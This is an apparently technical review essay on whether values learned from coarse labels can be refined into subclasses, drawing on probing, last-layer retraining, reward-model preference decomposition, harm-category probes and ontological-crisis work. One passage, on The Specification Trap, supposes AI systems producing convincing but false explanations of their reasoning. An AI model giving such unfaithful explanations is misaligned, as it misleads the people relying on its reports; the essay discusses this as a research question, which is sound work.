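But the large second weight also multiplies the noise, raising the standard deviation of the scores from 0.002 to about 0.1. This is still small compared with the gap between the breeds. The noise matters more if a system searches for the highest score, since the best of 1,000 poodles would score about 1.3 by chance alone.

The new head also changes the cats:

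| | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Poodles | 1 | 1 |
| Beagles | 1 | 0 |
| Cats at +0.01 | −1 | 0 |
| Cats at −0.01 | −1 | −1 |

As an unintended result, half of the cats now score as high as the beagles. No linear head on these two features can avoid the problem, because it must give the second feature the same weight for cats as for dogs. Adding a constant changes the errors but doesn't remove them. With weights of (0.75, 50) and a constant of −0.25, the dogs still get the right scores, but the cats get −0.5 and −1.5.

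A head with an extra layer could solve this by using the second feature only when the first is positive. A linear head would also work if the cats varied along a different axis from the dogs. With dogs at (1, ±0.01, 0) and cats at (−1, 0, ±0.01), the weights (0.75, 50, 0) and the same constant give poodles 1, beagles 0 and all cats −1. So whether a linear head works depends on whether the feature that separates the breeds also varies outside the concept, as fur length does among cats. Breed differences are at right angles to the difference between dogs and cats in both versions of the example, so that alone is not enough.

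In this example, a few labels are enough to find the breeds. Suppose the network has 512 equally noisy features, and someone assigns each new dog to the breed whose labelled examples have the nearer average. About 88% of the assignments are right with one labelled dog of each breed, and over 99.9% with ten of each. But if the features vary far more with brightness than with breed, the averages of a few poodles and a few beagles will differ mainly in brightness, and the method will do little better than chance.

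Nearest-neighbour accuracy may therefore be a better guide than linear-probe accuracy to whether a value can be refined with few labels, because researchers usually fit linear probes with many. In Xu and colleagues' network trained on 11 coarse labels, nearest neighbours were right only about a third as often. The weak clusters that Nguyen and Kornblith found within natural classes also suggest that refinement with few labels would be difficult.

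### When the subclasses have merged

If poodles and beagles have identical features, no new head can tell them apart, so separating them requires training the layers below as well.

Suppose the last layer of features is h = Va, where a is the vector of activations in the layer below and V is a matrix of weights. Ignore the activation function, keep the old head w fixed, and take one gradient step on a single beagle, using half the squared error and a target score of y. The features of any other input, with activations a′ in the layer below, then change by

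−η (w · h − y)(a · a′) w

where η is the learning rate. The beagle's score w · h is 1 and its target is 0, so the first bracket equals 1.

The change always points along w, the direction that separates dogs from cats. So as long as the old head stays fixed, training lowers the beagle's score by making its features more like a cat's, and does not create a separate feature for breed. Training a new head at the same time can avoid this.

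The size of the change depends on a · a′. If the layer below responds to poodles and beagles in nearly the same way, the value for poodles falls almost as much as the value for beagles, until training on some labelled poodles raises it again. If that layer has merged the breeds completely, training has to reach further down, to a layer that still separates them. In the worst case, the network has to learn the difference from the pixels.

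The closest thing to a direct test comes from Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*. They trained image networks on coarse labels and then supplied fine labels for a new set of images, as happens when the makers of a dataset divide up an old category. They compared three ways of learning the fine classes:

| Training on the fine labels | CIFAR-100, from 20 to 100 classes | iNaturalist, from 123 to 810 classes |
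|---|---|---|
| Coarse-only limit | 20% | 15.2% |
| New head on frozen features | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Whole network, starting from the coarse-trained weights | 65.8% | 73.6% |
| Whole network, starting from random weights | 65.4% | 65.7% |

The new head, trained on frozen features, did far better than the coarse-only limit, so the features had kept much of the fine detail. But training the whole network did better still, by 13 points on CIFAR-100 and 23 on iNaturalist. The frozen features were the main limit, and more labels would not have closed the gap. When Lin and colleagues doubled the number of images with fine labels, the new head improved only to 53.8% and 54.1%, while the fully trained network reached 71.3% and 84.5%.

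Starting from coarse-trained weights beat starting from random weights by eight points on iNaturalist but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. The advantage was larger when the labels became finer in stages, from order to family, genus and species. With 25,000 images at each stage, the network reached 63.2% accuracy on species, compared with 48.4% for a network trained from scratch.

Fitting a probe on the images used for coarse training may understate how readable the subclasses are. Lin and colleagues found no sign of this bias when they added fine labels to those images and fitted the new head on them. Accuracy was the same as with new images on CIFAR-100 and about four points higher on iNaturalist.

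Refinement used roughly 100 images per fine class on CIFAR-100 and 60 on iNaturalist, more than a handful. Lin and colleagues did not measure how well the networks kept their old judgements, but they found that continuing to train on the old images with their coarse labels helps. One way is to require the probability of "dog" to equal the sum of the probabilities of all the breeds. This raised accuracy on iNaturalist from 73.6% to 83.6%, almost as high as if all the old images had fine labels too.

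### Retraining the last layer

Research on spurious correlations gives more reason to think that changing only the head can work. On Waterbirds, one of the datasets used to test GEORGE, a network can get most answers right from the background alone. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) examines whether such a network also learns about the birds.

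A ResNet-50 trained on images in which the background always matched the bird got only 38.4% of test images right on the worst combination of bird and background. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, about the same as for a network trained on balanced data. The network had learned good features for the birds, but it relied heavily on the background when both were present. The remedy was to freeze the features and fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which every combination was equally common.

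This network started from ImageNet weights, which may account for many of its bird features, as pretraining accounted for much of the species information in Sevetlidis's networks. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar without pretraining. They made images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, both of which predicted the label. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the network ignored the bottom half and got 0% right on images where the two halves indicated different labels. A new linear classifier on the network's features could still classify the bottom half well if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but failed if it showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit. When the digit predicted the label only 99% of the time, the network learned to represent the cars and trucks too.

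Refining a value is harder than this in one respect. The bird and the bottom half of the picture both helped predict the training label, so training rewarded the network for representing them. Training on the label "dog" doesn't reward the network for representing the difference between a poodle and a beagle, because that difference doesn't help predict the label.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the retrained network remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

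*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* examines why the method works. The initial hypothesis was neural collapse. If the training features had collapsed onto class means dominated by the common groups, the original head would be biased, and refitting it on images whose features had not collapsed might correct it. But NC1, which approaches zero as features collapse, did not do so even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

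That favors refinement, because the features still varied within classes. But the measurement may overstate how much of that variation reaches the head. The researchers computed NC1 from 100,352 numbers per image, whereas the head of a standard ResNet-50 receives 2,048. They apparently used the features from before the network averages them over the positions in the image, and averaging could remove some of the variation.

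The evidence supported a different explanation, the balance of the examples. The researchers varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1, both in the original training set and in the set for the new head. The new head generally did better on the worst group only if its own examples were better balanced. Someone who wants to refine a value therefore needs new examples that include enough of the subclass whose value should change, not just more data of the old kind.

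Average accuracy stayed about the same after retraining, which suggests that a new head can leave most judgements intact. But judgements about a small group can change without affecting the average much.

### Preferences inside a reward model

Language models raise the same issue in a practical form. Developers often train a reward model, a network that scores a language model's responses, on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, write the score as w · φ, where φ is the feature vector of a prompt and response and w is the head. Training minimises the average of

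−log σ(w · (φ(better) − φ(worse)))

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. "Better" is a coarse label here. One response may be better because it is funnier and another because it is safer, and the label does not record the reason.

To recover the separate reasons, Luo and colleagues computed the difference φ(better) − φ(worse) for 550,000 pairs. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most, each at right angles to the others. Each direction can serve as a new head. To adapt to a new user, they combined the top 100 heads, giving more weight to those that best predicted a few of that user's choices.

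They tested this on five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour, with only five example pairs for each. These are the average accuracies:

| Heads | Small reward model (Gemma, 2B) | Larger reward model (Llama 3, 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| One head trained on all pairs | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random heads, reweighted (better of two kinds) | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components, reweighted | 90.0% | 93.1% |

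This is the best evidence that a few examples can be enough to refine a value. The distinctions seem to have been fairly easy to find, since the random heads gave the small model most of the improvement without any analysis of the preference data.

Luo and colleagues also report the best single component for each quality, with accuracy as high as 96.4% for humour. They chose the best of 100 components using the test examples, which inflates the figure. But with about 80 examples, the best of 100 components with random outputs would reach only about 64%, so selection can't explain most of the accuracy above chance.

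It is less clear that the networks learned these distinctions from the preference labels. Reward models usually start from language models already trained on large amounts of text about jokes, science and many other subjects. The method also worked on the features of an ordinary chat model, where it raised the average from 74.6% to 79.6%. The results therefore show that people can refine a value in a network with rich pretraining, as most reward models have, but they don't show that coarse preference labels produce the necessary features.

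Luo and colleagues tested each quality separately and don't show that tuning for one leaves the other judgements intact. For example, they don't report whether a head tuned for humour still preferred safe responses. The weights that worked best for scientific rigour had a correlation of −0.35 with those for storytelling, which is some reason for concern. The method also doesn't control what each component means, as they acknowledge, so a person would have to check.

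In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to frozen reward models to detect six qualities, including helpfulness and harmlessness. On the easier version of the test, the reward models did better on average than baseline models of the same size. But a probe for harmlessness scored only 54.5% on the reward model UltraRM-13B, compared with 78.1% on the baseline. This drop seems at first to suggest that preference training can erase important distinctions.

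The probes themselves may be the problem. Another reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, also scored exactly 54.5%, as would be expected if both probes gave every response the same label. A third, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 67.3% when the labels were "harmful" and "harmless", but 79.3% when a third label for minor harm was added. If the responses were the same, merging two of the three labels would have given at least 79.3% on the two-label task. Huo and colleagues trained each probe for a single pass with a low learning rate, so some may have been undertrained. They also describe the baselines as trained on preference data but list them under the names of ordinary chat models, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of preference training.

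### Kinds of harm

"Harmful" is another coarse concept that people may want to divide, for instance to treat questions about weapons differently from questions about tax evasion. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harm on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. The probes had an average accuracy of 90%.

However, each probe learned to distinguish one kind of harm from harmless prompts, not from other kinds of harm. A single detector of harm in general could pass all 55 tests, and the probes seem to have been close to such a detector. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probes' weight vectors. A probe for weapons and a probe for data theft shared nine of the ten words that activated each most strongly, including "Halifax" and "spokesman".

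The kinds of harm may still be distinguishable, because the remaining 5% could be enough to separate them, just as a tiny difference separates the breeds in the worked example. Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and found that new probes still detected the harm accurately, so the information was not confined to one direction. But testing this directly would require training probes to distinguish one kind of harm from another.

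It would also need a different network, because chat models learn from far more than the labels "harmful" and "harmless". Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a language model is trained on those two labels alone and then tested for whether its features separate the kinds of harm.

### Choosing which subclass keeps the value

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers a more general form of the problem. An agent's ontology is its model of the states the world can be in. If the agent's goal refers to states in that model and it then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, which De Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

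De Blanc proposes to translate the goal with a map φ from the new states to the old ones:

new utility of s = old utility of φ(s)

De Blanc looks for a map from the new model's states to the old model's, and another in the opposite direction, that let each model predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible. The first map can assign a new state to several old ones with different probabilities.

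In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, and then learns that there are five. The best map found in ten runs matches the old right-hand end to the new one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end. The new middle position corresponds about equally to the old second and third positions. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third position, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new fourth position and about 0.5 to the new third one.

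The map sends both poodles and beagles to "dog", so both inherit the full value of a dog. This is the same as keeping the old head. It's a sensible default, but the method can't remove value from beagles while keeping it for poodles, because it always gives the same utility to two new states that correspond to the same old state. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and limited to small models, but this limit would remain in a larger version.

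The same problem arises in decision analysis. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013) considers someone who splits the state "rain" into "downpour" and "drizzle". The person may know the probability of each but not its utility. Until someone assesses the utilities, the person can only use expected values.

A value learned for dogs in general is easier to refine if the network still separates the breeds, but that separation doesn't determine which dogs should keep the value. Suppose the network's features distinguish dogs by breed, age and whether the photograph was taken indoors, with two options for each. That makes eight kinds of dog and 256 ways to choose which kinds keep the value. The features don't favour any of these choices, but they let one decision about whether to keep the value cover a whole kind of dog instead of a single picture.

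A few examples may also leave the intended distinction unclear. If someone approves of a poodle on grass and rejects a beagle on a sofa, they might be judging the breed or the setting. The examples have to separate breed from setting, which is one reason balance matters so much in last-layer retraining.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a stronger claim about values trained into AI systems. It argues that concepts such as transparency can split as the systems change. At first, "transparent" may mean only that a system explains its reasoning clearly. Once systems can produce convincing but false explanations, people also need to ask whether an explanation is faithful. According to the paper, the original encoding cannot distinguish these two meanings, because the distinction did not exist at the time. New preference data does not help if it still uses the old vocabulary.

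If people keep marking both kinds of explanation as "transparent", the labels won't train the head to separate them. But features can contain distinctions that were never in the labels, as they did when Yang and colleagues merged airplanes and dogs into one class, provided the input shows the difference. A photograph usually shows a dog's breed, whereas the text of an explanation may not reveal whether it is faithful. If it doesn't, a network given only the text can't represent the difference, however it was trained.

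Stuart Armstrong, the researcher interviewed in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), works on concept extrapolation, the task of carrying a concept over to new situations. The training data may allow more than one way to do this. Suppose every dog in training both looked and behaved like a dog, and nothing else did either. The score

α × (looks like a dog) + (1 − α) × (behaves like a dog)

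is then the same on all the training data for every value of α. A robot that behaves like a dog but looks like a vacuum cleaner would get 1 − α, and nothing in the training data determines what that should be.

A system could look for such cases by comparing several heads that all fit the training data. If their outputs differ on a new input, it could ask a person or act cautiously. This would work for the robot, provided the features keep looks and behaviour apart, but not for the breeds, even if the features separate them perfectly. The old labels gave poodles and beagles the same value, so every head that fits those labels does too, and comparing the heads would not reveal that people now want to treat the breeds differently.
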